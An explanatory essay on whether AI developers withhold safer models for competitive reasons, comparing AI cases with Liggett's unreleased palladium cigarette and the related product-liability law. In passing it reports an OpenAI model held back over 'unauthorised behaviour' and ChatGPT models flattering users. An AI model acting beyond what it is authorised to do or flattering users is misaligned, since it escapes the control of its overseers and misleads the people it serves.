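# Do AI developers withhold safer models when competitors do not follow?

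## What counts as withholding a safer model

Companies sometimes have a version of a product that reduces a known hazard but keep it off the market because their competitors will not offer the same. The question is whether AI developers, such as the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, do this too. The best-known case comes from tobacco. In the 1970s the American manufacturer Liggett developed a cigarette that its researchers expected to be safer, then cancelled the launch because of fear of lawsuits and pressure from competitors, according to a summary by industry lawyers quoted in Givelber's *Pure Smoke* (2005). The closest AI case is a watermark for ChatGPT's text, a hidden pattern in word choice that lets software recognise the chatbot's writing. In August 2024 the watermark had been ready for about a year and OpenAI had not released it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate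 ChatGPT text detector* (2024), which relied on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

AI developers also hold models back for the opposite reason, because a new model is too dangerous to sell. Journalists write "delayed" or "shelved" in both cases, so telling the two apart requires knowing something about how a model gets from training to users.

### How a model reaches its users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey published in February 2026, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean very large amounts of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In post-training, developers tune the model with chosen examples and a scoring system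 that rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, alternating between tuning and testing until the model meets their specifications. Next they build it into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that puts several models, such as GPT-5, behind a chat window and adds web access and content processing. Developers usually also add filters at this stage to block harmful requests or answers. They then deploy the system, and afterwards monitor and update it.

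A developer can deploy a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to a few vetted customers, then to the public, or to the public in only one region. As long as the model runs on computers it controls, the developer can monitor how people use the model, close accounts, fix the model for everyone, and roll back to the previous version if the new one causes problems.

A developer can add a safeguard at almost any stage of a model's development or release, and the stage affects how easily an outsider could establish that the safeguard was ready. Texts about dangerous pathogens have to be removed from the training data before pre-training, so the safer version is a separate and very expensive model. A filter or watermark can be added near the end and works more like a switch that the developer turns on or off. Developers also combine safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring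 so that one failure does less damage, which the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. The hazard added by leaving out one layer therefore depends on the other layers, and an outsider who knows only that a filter exists cannot tell how much safer it would make the product.

Developers repeatedly tune and test a model before releasing it, so they probably accumulate a number of intermediate versions. One of these may well have scored better than the released model on some safety test, but it may also have been unfinished or worse at everything else. If every such version counted as a withheld safer model, practically every developer would be guilty of withholding all the time, and the accusation would be useless.

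Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. A correction reaches users only if the people running the copies choose to install it. Those people can also remove safeguards by training the model further, and further training can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it. Filtering the training data is at present the hardest safeguard to remove, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A developer of open weights therefore makes most of its safety decisions before release. It can publish a safer version later, but withdrawing the old one does little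 more than remove the developer's own download page, because existing copies stay in circulation.

### The terms

A *safety-improved model* is a version of an AI model or product that causes less of a known harm than the version its developer now sells. It may still be quite dangerous. Because the definition includes products, ChatGPT with a watermark counts as a safety-improved version of ChatGPT without one, even if the weights are identical.

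*Withholding* means keeping back a safety-improved version that is ready for use. The developer may never release it, may withdraw it, or may restrict who gets it. Users without access go on using the more harmful of two products that the developer could have given them. *Restraint*, by contrast, means holding back a model because it is dangerous, so users keep an older product that the developer considers less hazardous than the new one.

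*Dilution* is releasing the safer version and then weakening its safety features. *Following* means that competitors adopt the same safety improvement or an equivalent one. What counts as equivalent is a little open to argument, but a rival that builds its own watermark by another method has followed, while announcing a study of watermarks is not enough.

### A three-part test

A developer can withhold a safer version for reasons that have nothing to do with its competitors. The computing bill may be too high, or two departments may disagree about whose budget pays for it. To show that competition is the cause, one has to establish three things:

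1. A safer version was ready.
2. The developer did not fully release it.
3. The developer would have released it had its competitors followed.

Evidence that a company had a safer product ready usually consists of finished tests and preparations for sale. SourceWatch's *Project XA* records that Liggett stockpiled palladium, the metal in its new cigarette, for commercial production. For software, the equivalent would be a completed evaluation or working code that nobody has turned on. Evidence that the company withheld the product comes mostly from what it sells and where.

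The third is much harder, because it concerns a market that never existed. Companies seldom write down what they would have done if their rivals had behaved differently. They may also have several motives. A company may hear in one meeting that the safeguard makes mistakes, that lawyers dislike it and that customers would leave, and any one of these might have been enough to stop the release. When the company later explains its decision, it has an interest in citing the most respectable reason, such as "the technology is not mature" rather than "our users would go elsewhere", while its critics have an interest in citing the least respectable one.

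The best evidence that a developer withheld a safer model because competitors had not followed would be a document that makes release conditional on a rival's move. A company survey asking users whether they would switch to a competitor is nearly as good, since few companies pay to ask this unless the answer matters to the decision. If competitors later follow, one can also check whether the developer then releases its own version.

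A law that binds every company at once is a weaker test of whether competition had been holding a developer back, because a developer facing fines will comply either way. Its compliance shows that the safeguard was workable, but not why the developer hadn't adopted it earlier.

### Trying the test on real cases

In September 2026 OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain explained that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The case fails the first part of the test because OpenAI held the model back for being too hazardous. The delay counts as restraint regardless of what Google or Anthropic did that month.

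A safeguard that ships in only one region is harder to classify. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a text watermark for ChatGPT users in the European Union. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents it as a phased response to the EU's AI Act and warns that the technology is still at an early stage. A watermark good enough for the whole EU is hard to call unready for Canada, so the first part looks satisfied. The second is satisfied for everyone outside the EU who has to do without the watermark, which makes this partial withholding. The third part is doubtful. Anthropic had announced in August that it would watermark the output of its new models worldwide, as The Indian Express notes in *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*, so OpenAI limited its watermark to the EU even though at least one large competitor had already gone further. Other competitors may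 not have followed, however.

A developer may also release a safer chatbot and later make it more agreeable. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less. Users complained, and within days OpenAI gave GPT-5 a warmer tone. Because OpenAI released the safer version, this case may count as dilution, depending on how much of the flattery returned with the warmer tone.

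### Two versions in one laboratory

Real cases have missing facts, so this example is hypothetical. A laboratory has two finished versions of a chatbot that do equally well on every test of ability and cost the same to run. One gives harmful advice half as often as the other, but fewer test users prefer it in blind comparisons, and the laboratory releases the other version.

The company finished both versions and released only the more harmful one, so the case clearly meets the first two parts of the test. The third part, that competition drove the choice, is less certain. A company with no competitors might have made the same choice, because users who dislike a chatbot can stop using chatbots altogether.

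Suppose the laboratory expects the safer version to cost it 10 users in every 100. Of these, 2 would give up chatbots altogether (call this loss *q*) and 8 would move to a rival (call it *r*). Let *b* be the number of users the laboratory would give up for the sake of the reduced harm, whether out of conscience or fear of lawsuits. It ships the more harmful version when *q* + *r* is larger than *b*. If all its rivals adopt an equivalent safeguard, *r* falls to roughly zero, since switching no longer gets the user anything, and the laboratory will ship the safer version as long as *b* is larger than *q*. The third part of the test therefore holds only when

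*q* < *b* < *q* + *r*,

which with these figures means that *b* lies between 2 and 10. A laboratory willing to lose only 1 user in 100 would ship the more harmful version in any market, and its talk about competitors is an excuse. A laboratory willing to lose 12 would have shipped the safer version alone. Following may also be incomplete: if half the rivals hold out, part of *r* remains, and a laboratory with a *b* of 4 may stay where it is.

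The case therefore depends on what the laboratory would do if its rivals' chatbots had the same safeguard. Outsiders cannot observe *b* directly, but they may be able to infer it from the laboratory's behaviour. For example, the laboratory might already supply the safer version to customers who cannot easily leave, such as a school system in the middle of a long contract. Or the minutes of the release meeting might include a line like "revisit when the others do it".

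### Why withheld versions are hard to see

Outsiders mostly learn about the models that companies release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public has limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test the most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. It would therefore be very hard for outsiders to find out about a safer version that a company decided not to release.

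The tobacco industry illustrates how much can be hidden from outsiders. *Projects Lolita, Cosmic, Scum, Virile Female, etc* (2015), a study of the industry's internal project names, mentions a 1978 list from the manufacturer Brown and Williamson with 82 entries, whose names were mostly private jokes. Many of those projects presumably had nothing to do with health, but an outsider in 1978 could not have known which did, or that the list existed. Givelber cites the economist Steven Garber's point that innovation a company never pursues, for fear of liability, "cannot be seen or measured". A count of known cases is therefore a minimum and a poor guide to how often withholding happens, though this doesn't mean there must be many more.

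The ChatGPT watermark became known through leaks. Leaks are good evidence that a tool is ready, because the people who talk have often seen it work. *Watermarking AI output, again*, a post on the blog Language Log, reproduces a passage in which one of them told the Journal that release was "just a matter of pressing a button". Leaks are weaker evidence of motive, because leakers have usually taken a side in the internal dispute.

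Court discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each party must hand over its files, reveals more. Most of what historians know about the tobacco companies' private reasoning comes from documents obtained this way. But discovery is slow. The US government set out its account of the Liggett cigarette in a suit it filed only in 1999. The prospect of discovery may also lead companies to put less in writing. Givelber relays a complaint from the car industry that engineers avoid writing candid criticism of their own designs because a court may one day read it, although he adds that direct evidence of such effects is hard to find.

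Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their risks to investors, and they are legally liable for what they say. When Anthropic filed for its share sale in October 2026, it told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release, and that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. This is useful evidence that Anthropic recognises its competitors may not follow, but these statements do not identify a version that Anthropic finished and chose not to release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing, which is written for investors, plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. If he is right, an estimate of *b* based on the filing will be too low.

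System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, contain more technical detail but mainly describe the released version. Some include results for earlier snapshots. A snapshot that did better on a safety test than the final model would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't by itself show that the developer withheld a safer model, because every project produces many unfinished versions.

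The forum essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They agree that some safety research stays inside the companies, but agree less about why. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, reports pushback against publishing work that drew attention to extreme risks, while Leo Gao, who works there, says the company publishes most such research. The essay attributes most of the unpublished work to mundane causes such as lack of time, and offers other motives as speculation. One of these comes close to withholding a safer model, because a company that finds a safety technique too expensive to use keeps quiet about it to avoid criticism. In another, a company uses a safety technique in its own products but hides the method so that it will be the only safe supplier. That company hopes its competitors will not follow.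 All these accounts concern research papers and methods, and none of the employees describes a finished, safer model that their company declined to sell.

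## The safer cigarette that Liggett developed and did not sell

Liggett began work in 1955 on the safer cigarette, which it called XA and Tame internally. The chemist James Mold joined the company that year and was assigned to find out which ingredients of cigarette smoke gave laboratory mice cancer, according to SourceWatch's *James D. Mold*. Earlier in the decade, Ernst Wynder and his colleagues had produced tumours by painting tar from smoke on the backs of mice, and the wide press coverage had forced the industry to respond.

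### From mouse skin to a finished cigarette

Tobacco burns incompletely just behind the glowing tip of a cigarette, where there is little oxygen. Carbon compounds there turn into polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), a family of chemicals that cause cancer. Mold worked with the consulting firm A.D. Little on a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, made of palladium and magnesium nitrate. Liggett blended it into the tobacco so that more of the harmful by-products would burn up before the smoker inhaled them. SourceWatch compares this to the way palladium spark plugs help petrol burn more efficiently in an engine.

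Liggett tested the cigarette by Wynder's method. The treated tobacco cut tumours in mice by 95 to 100 per cent, according to *Efforts to Develop a "Safe Cigarette" Timeline*, compiled by FAMRI, a medical research foundation. Shapiro (2025) is more careful in *Dead ends*, a history of such products, and credits Mold only with eliminating some tumours.

The only estimate for a person is far lower than the result in mice. It comes from a lawsuit that Antonio Cipollone brought over the death of his wife Rose, who had smoked since 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Dr Harris, an expert witness for the family, calculated that switching to the palladium cigarette in 1971 would have reduced her risk of lung cancer by 8 to 17 per cent, according to the trial judge's opinion (Sarokin, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, 1988). Part of the difference from the mice is probably due to the 29 years she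 had already smoked ordinary cigarettes. Smokers get lung cancer at about 14 times the rate of non-smokers, according to a figure that R.J. Reynolds, another cigarette maker, attributes to the US Surgeon General. A cut of 8 to 17 per cent would leave that at roughly 12 or 13 times.

Accounts of the cost and duration differ. One SourceWatch page gives twelve years and $15 million, but further down it gives more than 20 years. SourceWatch's page on Mold gives 25 years. The longer figures probably count from 1955, and the shorter one from the start of the palladium work.

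The accounts also differ on when the cigarette was ready, which matters more. Harris assumed in the calculation that Liggett could have sold it by 1971. According to SourceWatch, it was ready for commercial production in 1978, and a leading Liggett researcher cited by Givelber put the date at 1979. By then the company had begun stockpiling palladium. But Shapiro recounts that when Mold presented the project to the board in 1978, its members could not believe that the company had spent millions of dollars without telling them. The board had not agreed to sell the cigarette before then, so the company may not have been ready to sell it even if the product was ready.

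Liggett dropped the project in about 1979 and forbade Mold to publish his research. It also used its patent to keep others from making the cigarette, according to the industry lawyers' summary that Givelber quotes.

### Mold, Meyer and the alleged threat

Mold later testified that Liggett gave up the cigarette because it feared lawsuits. He said the company felt that selling it would "seriously indict them" for having sold other kinds. This explanation does not depend on what competitors did. Mold had reasons to be bitter, since he had worked for more than two decades on a product that his employer then shelved. He was also a scientist describing a decision made mainly by lawyers, and he may not have heard everything they discussed.

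The claim that competitors intervened comes mainly from Lawrence Meyer, a lawyer who worked for Liggett from 1974 to 1986. Court documents in Washington State's lawsuit against the tobacco industry indicated that Meyer would describe other companies' threats to retaliate if Liggett did not stop work on XA. In August 1998 a judge ruled that the state could question him, as reported in the Seattle Times' *Ex-Tobacco Attorney Can Testify, Judge Rules* (1998).

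On the witness stand Meyer was less definite. He was recalling, about twenty years after the event, what he had heard from Joseph Greer, Liggett's general counsel, who had died in 1985. Greer had told him that a lawyer for Brown & Williamson, a larger manufacturer, considered the project "idiotic" and ruinous for both the industry and Liggett. The lawyer had warned that if Liggett went ahead, it could no longer take part in the industry's joint legal defence. Meyer sometimes seemed unsure of himself when he used the word "threat", according to a press report reposted by the Media Awareness Project as *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research*.

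The warning, if real, was serious, because cigarette makers often faced the same lawsuits and shared information to fight them. Liggett was the smallest of the top tobacco companies, as Solomon and Rogers note in *Turning a New Leaf*, and would probably have struggled to pay for an equally good defence alone.

The US government made the same allegation in stronger terms. In the suit it filed in 1999, it asked the court to find that Brown & Williamson had threatened Liggett's "very existence". According to SourceWatch's summary, the government alleged that Brown & Williamson's representative on a committee of industry lawyers delivered the threat, and that Liggett risked losing its place in the joint defence and its membership of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association. This was a proposed finding, which one side drafts for the judge to adopt. It may also rest on Meyer's testimony,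 in which case it doesn't independently support his account.

Judge Kessler issued her final opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* in August 2006. Its best-known conclusions about less hazardous cigarettes concern ordinary cigarettes that companies passed off as safer, which is almost the reverse of the Liggett story. According to *Judge Kessler's Findings*, from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the companies knew that smokers chose low-tar brands for a perceived health benefit and cancelled most of it by inhaling harder to get their usual dose of nicotine. Kessler ordered the companies to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar". She exempted Liggett from the penalties because she saw no reasonable likelihood of future violations, as Convenience Store News reports in *Judge Decides Against Tobacco Cos. in Racketeering Suit*. Because the exemption was based on Liggett's likely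 future behaviour, it doesn't confirm anybody's account of the 1970s.

Washington State and Liggett both had an interest in the version with a threat in it. The state was trying to prove a conspiracy. Liggett had broken with the rest of the industry, settled with 22 state attorneys general and admitted that cigarettes cause cancer, and it would look better if threats had stopped its safer cigarette than if its own lawyers had. Meyer, however, had left Liggett twelve years before he testified. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that Brown & Williamson's lawyer, Steven McCormick, told the court that the alleged conspiracy to hide health effects "just will not square with the evidence". He was answering the state's whole case, so his denial is too general to help much in assessing Greer's story.

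The industry lawyers' summary lists pressure from competitors among the reasons for Liggett's decision, but this may not be the lawyers' own view of what happened. The lawyers, from the firm Jones Day, worked for R.J. Reynolds and had no obvious motive to make the industry look worse than it was. However, their summary is probably the document that the Washington State Attorney General's Office (1998) won permission to use at trial. That document set out claims that opponents might bring against Reynolds, with the evidence for each, so the lawyers may have been recording an accusation they expected to hear.

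### The gentleman's agreement

Meyer's story is more plausible because the companies had apparently already agreed with each other to avoid the subject. Givelber describes a "gentleman's agreement" not to produce a safer cigarette, though a law review article he quotes describes a narrower agreement not to do biological research in the companies' own laboratories. When lawyers questioned the Philip Morris researcher Helmut Wakeham about this agreement, he conceded that he had once complained in writing about its effects. He had written that the industry's scientists had "not been permitted to make a contribution" because of the lawsuits.

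A company could easily get around the narrower promise by having its mouse-painting tests done elsewhere. Philip Morris sent most of the biological tests requested by its scientist William Farone to a laboratory it owned in Europe. Schwartz recounts in *Safer Smoke* that colleagues told Farone this was meant to keep the results out of reach of American courts and regulators.

Other companies broke the agreement. R.J. Reynolds opened an animal laboratory, known as the "mouse house", in 1965, then closed it and laid off the scientists in 1970. One of them said that Reynolds did not want to collect information that might be used against it. Company officials replied that an industry-funded research council could do the work more efficiently.

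Liggett ran skin-painting tests on mice for years, apparently without any punishment from the other companies. If Brown & Williamson did threaten it at the end of the 1970s, the likely trigger was the prospect of a launch. Liggett could keep its mouse tests private, but lawyers for dying smokers would have been able to see a treated cigarette on sale.

### Reasons that needed no rival

Liggett's lawyers would have had a problem with XA even if no other company had called. The evidence for XA came from mouse skin tests, and in court they were arguing that such tests proved nothing about people. According to PBS's *"Safer" Cigarettes*, Liggett could not advertise the cigarette's advantage without relying on tests it disputed, and a health claim would also have invited government scrutiny. But without that claim, smokers had little reason to try XA.

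Selling a safer cigarette could also be taken as an admission that Liggett's existing brands were unsafe, including Chesterfield, which it had sold for decades. Sarokin wrote that there was evidence of a safer design that was available and of a decision not to sell it for fear of such an admission. However, he was describing what a jury could reasonably conclude, before the defence had presented its case.

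He then dismissed the claim about the palladium cigarette, so the jury never ruled on it. Another expert, Dr Cohen, believed that Rose Cipollone would have tried the cigarette but could not say whether she would have kept smoking it. Even if she had, a reduction of 8 to 17 per cent did not show that it would probably have prevented her cancer. The jury awarded $400,000 over Liggett's old advertising, but an appeal court set the award aside in Becker's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1990).

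Smokers might not have wanted the cigarette. Shapiro writes, without giving a source, that those who tested it said it tasted awful. The stockpile of palladium is some reason to doubt this, since a company would normally find out whether people can tolerate a cigarette before buying metal for it. Still, similar products had failed. In 1975 Brown & Williamson introduced Fact, a cigarette designed to remove cyanide and certain other compounds from the smoke, and withdrew it two years later. British companies launched cigarettes containing tobacco substitutes in 1977 and stopped selling them within months.

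A company can also use poor taste as an excuse for not selling a safer cigarette. At Philip Morris, Farone noticed that the company quickly adopted a laser that cut the cost of punching holes in cigarette paper, while work on safer designs went on for years. The usual explanation was that these designs were not "consumer acceptable". A lawyer for Philip Morris told Schwartz that Farone was a bitter former employee with a motive to distort the evidence. Without the results of taste tests, an outsider can't tell whether smokers disliked the designs or the company didn't want to sell them.

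Nobody had shown that the palladium cigarette would save human lives. PAHs are one of four families of carcinogens that Farone distinguishes in smoke, and he ranks another, the nitrosamines, as the most dangerous. More smokers die of heart-related illness than of cancer, according to scientists whom PBS cites, and tests on mouse skin reveal little about heart disease. A cigarette with a reputation for safety may also keep people smoking who would otherwise have quit. These were reasonable grounds for caution, but they probably carried little weight with an industry that publicly maintained that nobody had proved ordinary cigarettes harmful.

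### Premier, which Reynolds did release

Fear of lawsuits did not stop every company. R.J. Reynolds began research on a new kind of cigarette in 1981. Its board, like Liggett's, learned about the project late, in July 1986, when the company had already spent $68 million on it. The directors were furious but let it continue. Shapiro puts the final development cost at about $300 million and mentions estimates as high as $800 million.

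Premier looked like a cigarette and contained tobacco pellets in an aluminium capsule. The smoker lit a carbon tip, which heated the tobacco instead of burning it. This avoided most of the harmful by-products of burning that the palladium in XA was supposed to destroy.

Reynolds had the same legal worry as Liggett. Givelber writes that the company's lawyers had arguments ready for why being able to make Premier did not put Reynolds at fault for not making it sooner. Reynolds also told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines, that it would make no health claims. The industry's position was that conventional cigarettes were not unsafe, and Premier would not change that position. Reynolds did want to advertise a "cleaner" smoke, and tried to persuade the advertising regulator that the phrase was not misleading.

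Premier went on test sale in 1988. It came with an instruction booklet on how to light it, and many smokers complained of a taste of charcoal. Reynolds estimated that people would need two or three packs to get used to it. Most smoked one cigarette, gave the rest of the pack to friends and did not buy another. The company had also just taken on heavy debt in a $25 billion buyout, which may have made it less willing to wait for sales to improve. It withdrew Premier in early 1989, less than a year after the launch.

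Health organisations opposed Premier too. The American Medical Association led a campaign to have the FDA regulate it as a drug-delivery device, and the American Public Health Association and state health departments also opposed it. PBS attributed this opposition to deep mistrust of companies that had spent decades denying the harm their products did. The organisations had some reason for that mistrust, given how misleading the term "low tar" had turned out to be.

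Premier weakens the argument that legal fear alone was enough to keep a safer cigarette off the market. Reynolds released it without waiting for competitors to do the same, because the company expected to make money. There is no sign that rivals punished Reynolds for it. Philip Morris responded by starting its own series of experiments, and an internal document from 1992 concluded that Premier had "probably changed the cigarette business forever".

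But the two cases differ in ways that may matter. Reynolds was a bigger company and had less to fear from fighting alone. Premier was a new type of device, whereas XA was ordinary tobacco with an additive, and a jury might easily have asked why Liggett had not put it into Chesterfields ten years earlier.

### Applying the test

XA passes the first part of the three-part test, with reservations. Liggett had begun preparing to produce the cigarette commercially, and it caused fewer tumours in mice. It was probably safer for people too, but this was not proven, and the benefit for long-term smokers was probably modest. XA clearly passes the second part, because Liggett never sold it.

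The third question is whether Liggett would have sold the cigarette if its competitors had done the same. Some obstacles would have disappeared. Brown & Williamson could hardly have expelled Liggett from the joint defence for selling a palladium cigarette while selling one itself. An unfamiliar taste would also have mattered less if every brand had it. But Liggett would still have feared lawsuits over its older cigarettes. A smoker with lung cancer could have pointed to the new cigarettes as proof that the old ones had been needlessly dangerous, and this would have been harder to deny if the whole industry was selling them.

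The patent counts against the idea that Liggett was waiting for its rivals to follow. A company that wants its rivals to follow offers them a licence, but Liggett is said to have used the patent to keep them out. It might also have done this if it had given in to its rivals and agreed to suppress the invention.

The pressure that Meyer described was also unusual. In the example of the laboratory with two chatbots, the laboratory would lose users to a rival if it acted alone. Liggett's rivals allegedly threatened to punish it for launching at all, by leaving it to face its lawsuits alone. The tobacco case therefore offers little evidence that a company will hold back a safer product merely because its competitors fail to copy it.

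The case passes the third part if Meyer's account is right and the threat was decisive, but fails if Mold's is right, because Liggett's lawyers would then have objected whatever the other companies sold. Mold's account has better support, since he worked on the project himself and the evidence in the Cipollone trial agreed with him, while we know of the threat only third-hand. Brown & Williamson quite likely did apply some pressure, but nothing in the testimony shows that Liggett would have launched the cigarette without it.

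## How a safer product can be used as evidence against older ones

If Mold was right, Liggett dropped XA because selling it would have helped smokers sue over its older brands. The same worry could arise for any company that makes a dangerous product safer, including an AI developer. The reasoning behind it, the implied-admission argument, has four steps:

1. A safer version shows that the hazard in the older product was real.
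2. It also shows that the company was able to reduce the hazard.
3. Courts will let people harmed by the older product use both facts, against the company and against competitors that sell something similar.
4. The company and its competitors are therefore better off if nobody ever sells the safer version.

R.J. Reynolds faced this problem with Premier, its safer cigarette. The cigarette companies had always told juries that cigarettes were inherently dangerous and that smokers knew as much about the dangers as the manufacturers did. According to Givelber, a successful Premier would have meant that Reynolds's other cigarettes were needlessly rather than unavoidably dangerous.

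### What a later improvement proves

Suppose a guest falls down a dark staircase and the owner installs a light the next day. The light is some evidence that the owner could have prevented the fall, but it doesn't prove that the owner was careless. In 1869, the English judge Baron Bramwell objected to the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

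A company can also dispute what an improvement implies about its older products. According to Givelber, Reynolds's lawyers were ready to say that Premier was meant only to calm worried smokers. If a new model depended on better chips or training methods, an AI developer could probably say honestly that it couldn't have built the model sooner. It would have more trouble saying this about a filter that its engineers could have added to the old model in a week.

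### Rule 407 and its gaps

Judges saw long ago that this kind of evidence might discourage repairs. In US federal courts, *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The committee that drafted the rule thought a repair was weak evidence of fault, but its main reason was to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

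The rule mostly defeats the implied-admission argument in federal court, except that a plaintiff may use the improvement to contradict a witness, or to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. The company can prevent the second use by conceding feasibility. The cigarette makers could not do this, because their whole defence was that nobody could make cigarettes safer. Reynolds's own legal analysis concluded that the rule gave it virtually no protection. Other companies can concede feasibility, but Mueller and Kirkpatrick, two evidence scholars whom Givelber quotes, call this strategy "only cold comfort". The concession may establish part of the plaintiff's case.

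A 1997 amendment made clear that Rule 407 covers only changes made after the injury. Suppose a developer releases a safer chatbot in August but keeps the old one available, and the old one harms somebody the following February. The release came before the harm, so Rule 407 does not keep evidence of it out of the trial. This leaves a large gap in the rule's protection for any product whose older version stays in use.

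States have their own versions of the rule. *Rule 407* of the Texas Rules of Evidence adds that a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a buyer can be used to prove the defect. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), which Givelber cites, California's highest court allowed evidence of a later design change in a strict-liability case, where the plaintiff must prove a defect but not carelessness. Many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT are in California's state courts.

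The rule protects competitors least. It is meant to avoid punishing whoever made the improvement, and federal appeals courts have generally not applied it when someone other than the defendant did so. If one developer sells a safer chatbot, people suing its rivals may therefore be able to use that chatbot as evidence more freely than people suing the developer itself. This gives rivals a reason to oppose the launch, as Brown & Williamson allegedly did. The developer has no legal reason to listen to them unless they can retaliate.

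### The reasonable alternative design

Showing that a product is dangerous is usually not enough to win a case about its design, since otherwise makers of kitchen knives would be liable for making them sharp. Many American courts also require proof of a "reasonable alternative design", a safer way of making the product that was practical and kept it useful for its purpose.

In *Rose v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (2008), the plaintiffs proposed cigarettes with less tar and nicotine as a safer alternative. According to the opinion on FindLaw, they accepted that their negligent-design claim would fail unless such an alternative was feasible and "measurably less dangerous". In a decision published by New York Courts, the trial judge thought they had enough evidence that the manufacturers had the knowledge and technology to make one. The appeal court dismissed the case because nobody had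 shown that smokers would accept such a cigarette.

Under this test, a safer version does its maker the most legal damage when it sells well. Premier's failure spared Reynolds that damage, and Givelber notes that the failure could also support the claim that any cigarette people will buy is inherently unsafe. A company that never sells its safer version gains a legal advantage, because plaintiffs have no sales figures to show that customers accept it.

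A company that withholds a safer product can still face claims based on that product's design. Liggett never sold XA, a cigarette designed to be safer, but Cipollone's lawyers built a claim on it. Judge Sarokin dismissed the claim for lack of proof of causation. California law also favors plaintiffs more than New York law does, because it allows them to win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

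Evidence that no competitor sells a safer product may help a company with a jury, but it is not a complete defence. According to Givelber, American juries in negligence cases have been free since at least the 1920s to find that a whole industry's standard is too low. If every AI developer left out the same safeguard, a jury could still decide that all of them had been careless.

### When withholding would pay

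Even if a safer version helps earlier victims sue, the company also has to consider future victims. Givelber argues that a company that knows how to reduce injuries and doesn't do so risks liability for every later injury, and possibly punitive damages, which courts add as punishment. He thinks these costs will typically outweigh the risk from past sales. Mueller and Kirkpatrick add that an improvement is more likely to pay for itself if the company makes it early in a product's life, when there are fewer past buyers to sue.

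This reply works in the following hypothetical case. Suppose a product has injured 1,000 people and will injure another 2,000 if nothing changes. All of them sue, and 10 per cent win. A safer version would halve the future injuries, so the company would lose 100 fewer cases. If the release also raised the earlier victims' chance of winning from 10 to 15 per cent, the company would lose 50 more of their cases. It would still lose 50 fewer cases overall, so it should release the safer version.

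If plaintiffs instead win only 1 per cent of the time, the safer version prevents just 10 lost cases. If the implied admission again adds five percentage points to the earlier victims' chances, the company still loses 50 more cases. Fear of an implied admission should therefore matter most to companies that are winning in court.

Cigarette makers were in roughly this position for decades. Congress required warnings on cigarette packets, and juries tended to blame smokers who had ignored them. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, also accepted that cigarettes could not be made safer and were not defective merely because they killed people. Givelber concludes that, considering liability alone, the rational choice for such a company was not to try to improve its product.

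He nevertheless doubts that liability determined how the companies behaved. Tobacco companies acted in much the same way in Britain and Australia, where the risk of being sued was low, although the American companies may have influenced them. Fear of regulation and concern about sales encouraged the same behavior. He thinks the companies would have acted no differently if courts had banned all evidence about safer cigarettes. He guesses that fear of lawsuits helped public health somewhat, because it stopped the companies from reassuring smokers with health claims that were probably false.

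The law review article *Tobacco Litigation, E-Cigarettes, and the Cigarette Endgame* is harsher on the industry. It argues that tobacco companies could probably have developed something like modern e-cigarettes decades ago, but abandoned and hid the work to protect cigarette sales and to limit regulation and lawsuits. This still fits Givelber's account, since both treat lawsuits as only one motive among several.

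### Is a chatbot a product?

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that product liability law covers products, not services, and that courts have typically treated software as a service. If ChatGPT is a service, people harmed by it may lose their strict-liability claims, and a safer version becomes less useful as evidence of a defect.

The best-known ruling for plaintiffs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of the app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that software could not be a defective product. Federal judge Anne Conway in Florida rejected this argument on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. She distinguished the app's design from the content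 of its conversations, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, and treated the chatbot as a product because the mother's claims concerned its design. But she was only deciding whether the case could continue, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Courts have disagreed about the same question in social media cases. In 2023, a California state judge dismissed a negligent-design claim because Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined each feature separately, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Negligence claims may still succeed. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

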